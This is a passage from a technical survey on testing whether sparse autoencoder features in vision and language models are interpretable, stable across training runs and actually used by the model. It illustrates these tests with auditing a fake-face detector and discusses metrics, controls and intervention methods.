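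The measures of interpretability mostly didn't agree with each other. Neither the automated score nor the MonoSemanticity score, which measures how alike a latent's images are, correlated strongly with any other measure. The sparser dictionaries also contained more directions that were nearly identical, although the linear representation hypothesis predicts that sparsity and well-separated directions go together.

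Part of the disagreement may come from how the MonoSemanticity score was calculated. This version divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the pairs' total weight, so a latent that activates rarely gets a score near zero, however similar its images are.

Predicting activations is also easier with random images than it would be in an audit. A label like "bird's tail" is enough to tell an image that strongly activates the latent from a photograph of a car, but not to tell two similar birds apart. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore paired images that looked alike to the vision model but differed sharply in one latent's activation. They asked GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, which image in each pair activated the latent more, so guessing would be right half the time.

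With only a written label, the model was right 59–63% of the time on collections of bird and car images, and 71–74% on ImageNet. Showing it the top images instead of the label raised its accuracy on birds and cars to 61–67%, and adding images that barely activated the latent raised it further, to 68–73%. This improvement takes little extra work, which suggests that an auditor should ask for low-activation examples along with every label.

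Gu and colleagues also increased or decreased a latent in the patches where it was most active, then used a decoder to generate an image from the edited activations. For one latent, the ordinary examples suggested pale tail feathers but could also have shown the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the latent turned the tail bright white, which ruled out the other readings. Adding such images to the high- and low-activation examples raised accuracy by another 1 to 2 percentage points on birds and cars. However, the edits moved the latent in the intended direction only 64% of the time.

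### Matching latents to human annotations

None of these tests compares latents with an independent record of what the images show. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses two datasets that have such a record. CUB contains bird photographs with annotations for 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object.

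They treat each latent as simply on or off, and compare the images on which it is on with those that have the attribute:

F1 = 2 × (images with both) / (images with the latent on + images with the attribute)

Because of feature splitting, several latents may share one attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a small coalition of latents, which counts as on if any member is on. Suppose that images 1 to 4 out of ten show a striped belly, and that the dictionary has three candidates:

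- latent A is on for images 1 and 2
- latent B is on for images 3, 4 and 5
- latent C is on for images 1 to 7

The best single match is C, with an F1 of 0.73. The coalition method starts with A instead, because it chooses latents by a version of F1 that penalises false activations more than missed images. It then sets aside images 1 and 2 and adds B, the latent that best fits the remaining striped bellies. Together, A and B are on for images 1 to 5, with an F1 of 0.89. The method stops when adding another latent no longer improves F1 or, in the main experiments, when it has three latents.

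The MATCHScore is the average F1 over all attributes. A larger dictionary has more latents that could fit an attribute by chance, so Klotz and colleagues usually subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Coalitions scored higher than single latents for all four types of autoencoder tested. All four still scored well below linear probes trained on the same image vectors, so the probes recovered much information about attributes that no small group of latents captured.

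### Changing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label well because it responds to something that often appears with the labelled object. In one dictionary of 2,048 latents, the latent matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, at least one of which had no visible ball. Tennis and balls usually appear together in COCO, so F1 alone can't show which of them the latent detects. Removing the ball from a tennis photograph and checking whether the latent stays active can distinguish them.

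Klotz and colleagues used an image generator, FLUX.2, to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute. Their synCUB collection has 2,933 pairs covering 43 bird attributes. In one pair, a plain breast becomes spotted while the species, pose and background stay the same. In synCOCO, which has 2,534 pairs, the generator removes one kind of object from an everyday scene.

They measure the response to these edits with the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. For each pair, they record whether the coalition for the added attribute is on (1) or off (0) in each image, and subtract the value before the edit from the value after it. The average over all pairs is Δadd. The same calculation with the coalition for the removed attribute gives Δrem. Then

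TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

Suppose that in ten image pairs, the edit changes a plain breast to a spotted one. The "spotted" coalition is on in two images before the edit and eight after it, so Δadd = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The "plain" coalition drops from seven images to three, so Δrem = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The TAPAScore is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0. The highest possible score is 2, but on synCOCO the maximum is 1 because the edits only remove objects and Δadd is set to 0.

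### Trained, untrained and random

A measure of interpretability should be lower when there is nothing to interpret. Klotz and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, a simpler control than the frozen random dictionaries that other researchers use.

| Measure | Untrained autoencoder | Random activations |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHScore | clearly lower | clearly lower |
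| TAPAScore | near zero | near zero |
| MonoSemanticity score, averaged over latents | little change | little change |
| FMS, which trains a predictor to link latents to attributes | little change on CUB | little change on CUB |
| CKNNA, which checks whether similar images stay close together | higher than when trained | lower |

Only MATCHScore and TAPAScore, the paper's own two measures, consistently separated the trained autoencoders from the controls. FMS did so on COCO. The comparison is a little unfair to the MonoSemanticity score, which was meant for single latents, as the paper acknowledges. But a team that reported only the average MonoSemanticity score could hardly show that training had achieved anything.

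The two successful measures sometimes give different dictionaries the best score. For TopK autoencoders trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird photographs, the adjusted MATCHScore rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved up to about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off, but TAPAScore fell in the larger dictionaries for three of the four types. This is probably because a large dictionary has more latents like the tennis one, which fit the annotations in ordinary photographs but don't respond when the attribute itself changes.

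Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their largest had only 4,096 latents, and the pattern varied with the model. The decline was generally milder with DINOv2, and on birds the Matryoshka autoencoders had their highest TAPAScores at the largest sizes. Two types of autoencoder also reconstructed unseen bird photographs less accurately as the dictionary grew. This is a sign of overfitting, so a larger training set might change the best size. An auditor would be safer measuring TAPAScore at several sizes than adopting the recommended size.

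### Errors in annotations and edits

Annotations limit both measures, because a latent can match only recorded attributes. One coalition matched to "orange upperparts" was also highly active on birds with orange underparts, so it had picked up the colour but not its location. For "striped breast", some apparent errors were mistakes in the annotations. Purple underparts were so rare that none of the four most activating images showed them. A fake-face detector is likely to have the same difficulty with a new kind of forgery, because it is rare at first and has no established name.

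Image generators don't always make only the intended change. People reviewed every synCOCO pair that had passed an automatic check and rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. For synCUB, people reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged, and a later blind review suggested that about 10% of the unflagged pairs were faulty.

Klotz and colleagues also checked coalitions for attributes that an edit was supposed to leave unchanged. These coalitions switched on or off in about 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The researchers consider these rates low, but 21% is high if an auditor needs to distinguish two cues at the same jawline. It is also unclear how much of the switching comes from unselective latents and how much from imperfect edits.

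Generated pairs are also a problem when the model under test is a fake-image detector, because the generator leaves its own traces in the edited picture. An edit meant to soften a face's boundary therefore also adds evidence that the picture is fake. Ordinary image processing avoids this. An auditor could take a real portrait, soften the jawline in one copy without changing the colours, and shift the colour of the neck in another while keeping the edge sharp. All the copies, including an unedited one, would need the same file format and compression. A latent for boundary blur should activate on the softened copy but not on the recoloured one. If it activates only when both changes are present, "blur" is too broad a label. An artificial blur may still differ from the seam that a face-swap tool leaves, so the auditor would also need real forgeries with and without a visible seam.

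## Testing whether a feature is a stable property of the model

Even if a latent activates on the softened portrait and not on the recoloured one, so that "blur" is a good label, it could still be a product of the autoencoder rather than the detector. Training favours any set of directions that rebuilds the activations from a few latents at a time, and another training run might produce a different set. To check this, researchers replace part of the autoencoder or the model with random numbers, retrain from a different random start, or make small changes to the input. They have done most of this work on language models, so many of the figures below are only a rough guide to image detectors.

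### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary autoencoders on language models alongside three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction. Only the encoder, which sets when each latent activates, can learn.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights fix which inputs score highly on each latent. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
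- With a soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

These versions would do far worse if the usual scores showed that an autoencoder had found the model's own features. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best latent predicts a known concept, such as sentiment. Random guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter the model's answer about one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering its answers about others, such as the language people speak there.

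| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance rebuilt | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained one. But no single handicapped version matched the trained one on every score. Across three layers in two models, the trained autoencoders reconstructed significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

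The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. If r is a latent's random start and f is a concept direction at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 to f. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can learn a good deal within its limit. But this doesn't explain the whole result, because causal editing still scored 0.68 with a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity to f of only about 0.31.

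Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders, which seems right. A near tie could mean that training the directions achieves little, or that the score is too coarse to detect what it achieves. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audits SAEBench, the standard collection of such scores for language models. Chanin advises against using two of the scores, neither of which is in the table, and found noise in the rest.

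Artificial data give more direct evidence because the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 directions, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder they tested reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If real detectors behave similarly, an autoencoder is especially likely to miss a trace left by a rare new forgery tool.

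For vision, they compared autoencoders trained on CLIP with entirely random ones by looking at the images that activated rare latents. Some trained latents in two of the four layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' comparison with an untrained autoencoder is better evidence for vision models because it used human annotations.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

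Another control randomises the model rather than the autoencoder, as Adebayo and colleagues did for heat maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many settings, automated interpretability scores were similar to those for the trained models, especially for larger models. Scores fell to about chance only when they gave the model new random numbers as input for every occurrence of a word.

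A random network can pass on structure already in its input. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few words, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words. One reply to the forum question *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring method. The scores do not show that the model learned anything, but a trained model's latents may still be different in kind from those of a random model.

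This matters more for a blur latent than for a "tennis match" latent. Blur is visible in the pixels of a small area, so an untrained vision network might well yield a latent for it. Finding such a latent in a trained detector would then be weak evidence that the detector learned to detect blur, though it might still use it.

An auditor needs to know what score an untrained copy of the detector would get. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, repeats its whole analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained for other equations. It counts a result only if the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the scores from those networks. It rejects the easier control of shuffling a concept's values across locations, because shuffling destroys smoothness and every smooth concept then passes. The same objection applies to shuffling captions between the squares of an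 image, as Chiaburu and colleagues did, because neighbouring image patches also resemble each other.

### Retraining from a different start

To compare two dictionaries, researchers first have to pair up their latents. Suppose latents A and B from one run have these cosine similarities to X and Y from another:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with its nearest neighbour, X, leaves Y for B, and the total is 1.0. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which here is A with Y and B with X, at 1.65.

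Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this method to language models. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other autoencoder, both with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the same data in the same order, shared 42% of their latents. The shared proportion was 30% for a larger model and autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

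Many of the unshared latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label scored 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only 0.10. A clear label therefore doesn't indicate that a second auditor would find the same latent.

Overlap between runs was higher with smaller dictionaries and longer training, and higher with the older ReLU design than with TopK. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93% match across five runs for a language-model dictionary of just 15 latents, where paired latents counted as matched if their cosine similarity was above 0.7. For CLIP and similar models, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most active latents were stable and most others were not.

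Two latents can point the same way and still activate on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what matched latents do in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent and recorded the change δ in the model's output, then separately removed its partner from another run and recorded the change δ′. The error is

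ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so a partner whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes. Each setting had five training runs and 640 sampled latents.

| Model and layer | Latents in dictionary | Active per patch | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass in all four other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
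| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, but this is a weak control because random directions rarely come close to learned ones. The failures among good matches are more informative. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with both similarities above 0.7 failed, so similar weights don't guarantee a similar effect.

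Li could not test whether latents that passed kept their meaning, because the object annotations were enough to name fewer than one latent in ten. The outputs were also general-purpose image vectors, so the two latents in a passing pair might still affect a detector's output differently.

### More data, the same scores, different latents

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations from three language models with versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction and sparse probing results were often close to the full version's even at 5 million, but many latents did not match. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the full version by Paulo and Belrose's standard was 2% at 5 million, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU autoencoder, the share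 rose from 28% to 47%.

In one loosely matched pair, the small-data latent responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code. An auditor who checked only the scores would have no reason to suspect such a difference.

More data might also raise Li's figures for vision models. Those autoencoders were trained for many passes on only 4,000 images, which gave at most about a million vectors.

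### Small changes to the input

Even within one dictionary, a latent may switch off when nothing important in the input has changed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures this for TopK autoencoders on language models, defining a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning.

TopK makes an explanation likely to change when the image barely has, because only the highest-scoring latents activate. Suppose the limit is two latents, and those for hair, blur and background score 3.00, 1.52 and 1.50 on a portrait. If saving the file again changes blur to 1.49 and background to 1.51, background replaces blur in the explanation, although neither score has changed much.

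In GPT-2, raising the limit on active latents from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered the average sensitivity of rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497. Dictionary size had little effect on sensitivity. The higher limit narrowed the gap between the last latent included and the first one excluded, which was below 0.01 for 54% of examples at 128, compared with 10% at 32. An auditor who picks the setting with the best reconstruction may therefore get the least dependable rare latents.

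Huang and colleagues added a training term that keeps active latents ranked above their nearest competitors when the input text is reworded. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555. It helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in a Gemma model.

Deliberate changes can do more damage. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in most of the scenarios tested, tiny edits to text can change which concepts an autoencoder identifies without notably changing the language model's activations. If the same is possible with images, a forger could alter the explanation that a moderator sees without changing the detector's verdict.

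The auditor has to choose changes that leave the labelled property intact, such as a slight shift of the crop for a latent labelled as boundary blur. Otherwise, a latent that switches off may be responding correctly to a change in the property it tracks. For example, rewording a text can remove the word that a latent tracks, and saving a portrait as a JPEG changes the image's compression, which another latent may track.

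### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Unstable latents are not necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that in GPT-2, the space spanned by a group of unstable latents can recur across runs even when the individual latents don't. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another might describe the same plane with (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The best pairing gives each latent a similarity of only 0.6, so neither counts as shared.

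This suggests reporting groups of latents instead of single ones, but Li's results for vision models are discouraging. For pairs with weak matches, Li tried to reproduce the first latent's contribution with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary. In each setting, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs then passed. A shared space of directions is apparently not enough to reproduce a latent's contribution if the latents activate on different patches.

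More data alone can't show that a feature is a stable property of the model. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, training on a sample and training on the full data lead to the same latents, but only if training finds the best dictionary and there is only one. The second condition can fail, as in the earlier example where odd eyes and a colour jump both rebuilt the activation (3, 1) exactly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the same problem for explanations of networks in general, since several different explanations can pass the same tests. Passing is therefore much stronger evidence that an explanation fits than that it is the only one that does.

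### What an audit should report

A large dictionary may also contain a latent that matches a concept only by chance. Suppose an auditor has ten blurred and ten sharp portraits, and a dictionary of 73,728 latents that each activate on ten of the twenty at random. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten portraits from twenty, so the chance that at least one latent activates on exactly the blurred ones is about one in three. The auditor should choose the latent on one set of images, test it on another, and state how many latents the search covered. Running the same search on a random dictionary shows how closely the best latent matches by chance.

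An experiment that removes a chosen latent also needs a control. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies spatial reasoning in vision-language models, removes randomly selected latents from the same layers to check that removing arbitrary latents doesn't produce the same effect.

For an explanation like "flagged because the face boundary is blurred", a report should therefore include:

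- the number of training runs, how many contain a match for the blur latent, and whether removing each match changes the detector's output in the same way
- every score used to support the explanation, next to the scores of the three frozen versions and of an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the detector
- how often the latent stays active after small shifts, resizing and recompression, and how far the detector's own score moves under the same changes
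- the number of latents searched, and the result on images that played no part in the search

Comparing training runs need not take much computation. Li found that comparing what two latents add at their own layer predicted the result of the full output test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. An auditor can therefore screen the whole dictionary this way and run the full test only on the latents that appear in explanations.

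## Testing whether the model uses the feature

A detector may not use a blur latent even if the latent reappears in every training run and responds only to soft edges. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change the latent's value inside the model, run the rest of the model, and check whether the score changes.

### Readable but unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with interventions in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. They used linear probes to read the count from single patches and from the classification token. They also made pairs of images, one with two shapes and one with a shape removed. They then copied a vector from the model's run on one image into its run on the other and checked whether the model's count changed.

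In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count from patches containing a shape. Yet copying one of these patches from the two-shape image into the one-shape image made the model count two shapes, although the patch held the same square in both images. In the final layers, probes read the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the classification token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the answer only in the final layers, perhaps because attention was still adding information to it before then.

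The pattern held across 20 image pairs. The images were very simple, so the exact layers can't be assumed to match those in a fake-face detector. But the experiment shows that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use and miss information that it does use.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a powerful enough probe can also succeed by exploiting noise, without finding the property at all. One safeguard is a control task. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes one for text, in which researchers give each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train a probe to predict it. For faces, they could give each person a random label. If the probe scores 95% on blur and 90% on the random labels, its high score on blur is weak evidence that the model represents blur.

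Amnesic probing removes whatever the probe relies on and reruns the model. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the removal must be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, changing nothing else. Both are difficult with sparse latents because several latents may share one concept and their directions overlap.

### Four interventions

Let S(h) be the detector's score when the activation at one layer is h. Let z be the value of a latent and d its direction. Four interventions are common:

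- Ablation removes the latent's contribution: h′ = h − zd.
- Activation patching gives the latent its value from another image: h′ = h + (z_source − z)d. Huang and Chang patched whole vectors in the same way.
- Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching from the gradient, without running the edited model: S(h′) − S(h) ≈ (z_source − z) · ∂S/∂z.
- Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction: h′ = h + αd.

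These edits leave the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place, as in Stevens and colleagues' experiments. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also treats this error as a separate component, so researchers can measure how much of a decision depends on information the latents don't capture.

Suppose the activation on a forged portrait is (3, 1, 0.5). The soft edge latent supplies the 3, and the colour jump latent supplies the 1. No latent supplies the 0.5, so it is reconstruction error. The rest of the detector adds the three numbers, caps the total at 2 to get a score, and flags the portrait if the score is 1 or more.

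| Latents removed | Activation | Score | Actual drop | Gradient estimate of drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 0.5) | 2 | – | – |
| Soft edge | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Colour jump | (3, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The gradient estimate is zero in every row because the total, 4.5, is far above the cap, so a tiny change in either latent has no effect. Integrated gradients, which *SAGE* (2024) recommends for this problem, averages the gradient as the latent rises from 0 to its actual value. For the soft edge latent, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 0.5, then 0 from 0.5 to 3, so the average is 1/6. Multiplying this by the latent's value, 3, gives the correct drop of 0.5.

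Attribution patching is popular because it estimates the effect of every connection in a network with only two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas real patching needs a separate run for each connection. Researchers can also combine the estimates into a graph of how latents at one layer affect those at the next, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to models that take images. But the usual estimates assume that the same latents stay active after an edit. In a TopK autoencoder, an edit can change which latents rank in the top K and are therefore active, and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) finds that these switches account for most of the change in latent values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly treats large attributions as candidates to check by patching or ablation.

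### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A feature is necessary for a verdict if removing it changes the verdict, and sufficient if adding it produces the verdict. In the example, neither latent is necessary, because removing either one leaves the portrait flagged. Each is sufficient, however, because a genuine portrait with the activation (0, 0, 0.5) scores 0.5, and patching in either the soft edge or the colour jump moves the score past the threshold. An auditor who only removed latents one at a time would wrongly conclude that the detector does not use colour.

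Specificity means that the intervention changes what it should and little else. Each claim needs its own controls:

| Claim | Intervention | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Remove the latent from flagged fakes | Remove other latents of similar strength; subtract random directions of equal length |
| Sufficiency | Patch the latent into genuine faces | Patch in other latents of similar strength; add random directions of equal length |
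| Specificity | Repeat both edits on other images and tasks | Compare with moving the decision threshold |

Intervening along random directions tests whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the verdict. A latent can easily have a larger effect than a random direction, so a better comparison is with other latents that are about as active on the same images. Here too, it is important to choose the latent on one set of images and measure its effect on another, because the largest of 30,000 measured effects is probably an overestimate.

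*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) checks for side effects by setting each latent to zero and measuring the shift in a language model's whole distribution over next words, not just in the answer under study. For a vision-language model, an auditor could ask unrelated questions about the same image. Kravets and colleagues' edits that removed objects from descriptions but added invented details would fail this check.

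The threshold comparison matters most when researchers present steering as an improvement. If steering adds 0.22 to the score of each of the ten faces from the first section and the threshold stays at 0.5, the detector catches five fakes instead of four but clears three genuine faces instead of four. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 without steering has the same effect. The AUROC stays at 0.88, so the steered detector flags more faces as fake but is no better at telling fakes from genuine faces. The same comparison applies to interventions on excavator warnings.

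### Which latents drive CLIP's answers

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used attribution to look for unexpected cues in CLIP. They trained TopK autoencoders with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active at a time, on the classification token after the last transformer block. For each image, they estimated how much the match y would fall if a latent were zero:

R = z · ∂y/∂z ≈ c · z · (L − y · cos(v, x))

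Here v is the latent's direction after CLIP's final processing steps, x is the image's embedding, and c is a positive scaling factor. L is the cosine similarity between v and the text's embedding.

L alone is the logit lens, a popular way to judge how a latent affects the output. It gives a latent the same value for every image, regardless of how active the latent is or what else the image contains. Suppose L is 0.30. In an image where y is 0.25 and cos(v, x) is 0.2, the term in brackets is 0.25. In an image where y is 0.30 and cos(v, x) is 0.9, it is 0.03. The second image's embedding already points in almost the same direction as the latent, so increasing the latent slightly hardly changes the match.

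Dreyer and colleagues applied the deletion test to latents instead of pixels. For 50 images in each of 100 ImageNet classes, they set the ten most relevant latents to zero one after another. Their method scored about 17, the logit lens 20.0 and a random order about 25, where lower is better. Much of the logit lens's weakness comes from the fact that it leaves out activation strength. Multiplying it by the latent's activation made it about as good as their method at deletion, though often worse at insertion.

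The choice of images matters too. When the researchers ranked latents by their average attribution over randomly chosen images instead of images of the class in question, every method that depended on those images did much worse, and the logit lens performed best. An auditor should therefore average attributions over the kind of image the explanation is about.

To find unexpected cues, Dreyer and colleagues first recorded how relevant each latent usually was on genuine images of a class. They then looked at images from other classes that also matched the class name well, and flagged latents whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above the usual level. If a latent's relevance averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, a value of 0.04 is four standard deviations above and would be flagged. After reviewing the flagged latents by hand, they counted 232 failure cases:

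- 78 involved compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat"
- 76 involved words with several meanings, such as "crane"
- 57 involved spurious correlations
- 21 involved writing in the image

This is a practical way to search for shortcuts that nobody has thought to label. But it starts from images that wrongly score high, so it can't find a cue that makes a detector miss its target.

One case study used a linear classifier, trained on embeddings from a medical version of CLIP, to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. Two of the latents that most influenced the classifier towards "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

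The classifier clearly responds to redness. However, the average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3% to about 71%, so most of the effect resembles a shift of the threshold towards "not melanoma". That shift is still dangerous if one clinic's camera gives redder pictures than another's. Editing the image may also have changed many latents besides the two red ones. To link the effect to those two, a researcher could patch their values from the reddened image into the run on the original and measure how much of the change this reproduces.

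Dreyer and colleagues then trained a second classifier while randomly varying the embeddings along the red direction. Adding red lowered this classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 for the first, which is good evidence that the attributions identified a problem worth fixing.

### Two useful sets of latents together

Explanations often cite several features, so auditors also need to know whether the combined effect of edits equals the sum of their separate effects. In the worked example, removing one latent lowers the score by 0.5 and removing the other doesn't change it, but removing both lowers it by 1.5.

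Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, studied this in Qwen3-VL-8B. A probe at layer 21 could tell seven kinds of visual puzzle apart with 99.4% accuracy, so Zhou trained a TopK autoencoder there. From the training puzzles, Zhou selected a "pattern" set of latents that were more active on the task in question than on others, and a "global" set that separated complex reasoning from plain captioning. The intervention multiplies the chosen latents by a scale λ in every image patch:

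h′ = h + Σ (λ − 1)zd

Scaling the pattern set by 2.0 usually raised accuracy slightly, while scaling both sets together by 0.5 lowered it. The table gives the changes in percentage points on the synthetic puzzles and four existing collections, all measured with the same latents.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Pattern set, scale 2.0 | Both sets, scale 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic puzzles | 70.8% | +0.37 | −1.71 |
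| NLVR2 | 89.5% | +2.54 | −6.29 |
| VSR | 82.8% | +1.37 | −4.53 |
| SNLI-VE | 40.7% | −0.33 | −3.18 |
| CLEVR | 53.2% | +1.53 | −2.68 |

Zhou concludes that the two sets interfere with each other and attributes this to their average directions being partly opposed (cosine similarity −0.33). Zhou chose the scales so that both edits changed the activations by about the same amount, which rules out a larger joint edit as the explanation.

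The results support a weaker conclusion. According to the formula, a scale of 2.0 doubles the latents and a scale of 0.5 halves them, so the experiment compares strengthening one set with weakening two. Weakening useful latents should lower accuracy even without interference. Strengthening both sets by a matched amount would be a better test.

On the synthetic training puzzles, the joint edit changed 14.73% of answers, and so did a control edit with shuffled latents. The changed answers alone therefore don't show an effect specific to these latents. Accuracy, however, fell by 1.67 points with the real sets and 0.67 points with the shuffled ones.

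A scale of 1.0 should leave the model unchanged, but at layer 10 it lowered accuracy by 16 points, which suggests a technical problem. The software may have replaced the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and discarded the reconstruction error. If that also happened at layer 21, it could have inflated the study's most striking result, that setting the pattern set to zero changed 57% of answers. Running every intervention once with no edit is a simple way to catch such problems.

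### Debugging a single answer

*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is an interface that lets people inspect and remove latents while a vision-language model answers a question. The latents come from an autoencoder that describes the patches in the vision encoder. For each word of the answer, the interface weights each latent's activation on every patch by the word's attention to that patch, then lists the latents with the highest averages. Users can set these latents to zero and compare the new answer with the old one.

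In one case, LLaVA-NeXT-8B described an elderly person with a walker as sitting. The highest-ranked latents included ones for wheelchairs and sitting, and removing them changed the answer to "standing". In another, the model described an ambiguous drawing as a duck until the researchers removed the duck latents and strengthened the rabbit ones. In a third, the model seemed to underuse a cue. Asked whether a cup was on a surface or a hand, it answered "surface", although latents for gloves were active. It answered correctly once the question mentioned a mitten.

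These cases are useful for forming hypotheses, but there are only three, and Lim and colleagues report no control with random latents. Such a control matters because, when a question has two possible answers, almost any large disturbance might switch one to the other. Lim and colleagues warn that a concept can reappear through a related latent after its main latent is removed, so the interface groups latents that activate similarly across the words of an answer and lets users remove a whole group at once.

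### Edited activations may be unnatural

If an edit produces an activation that no image would produce, the model's response may not reveal how it handles real images. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that such edits are common. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. An edit that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The paper also shows that sparse autoencoder reconstructions and two popular kinds of patching moved real models' activations away from their natural distribution.

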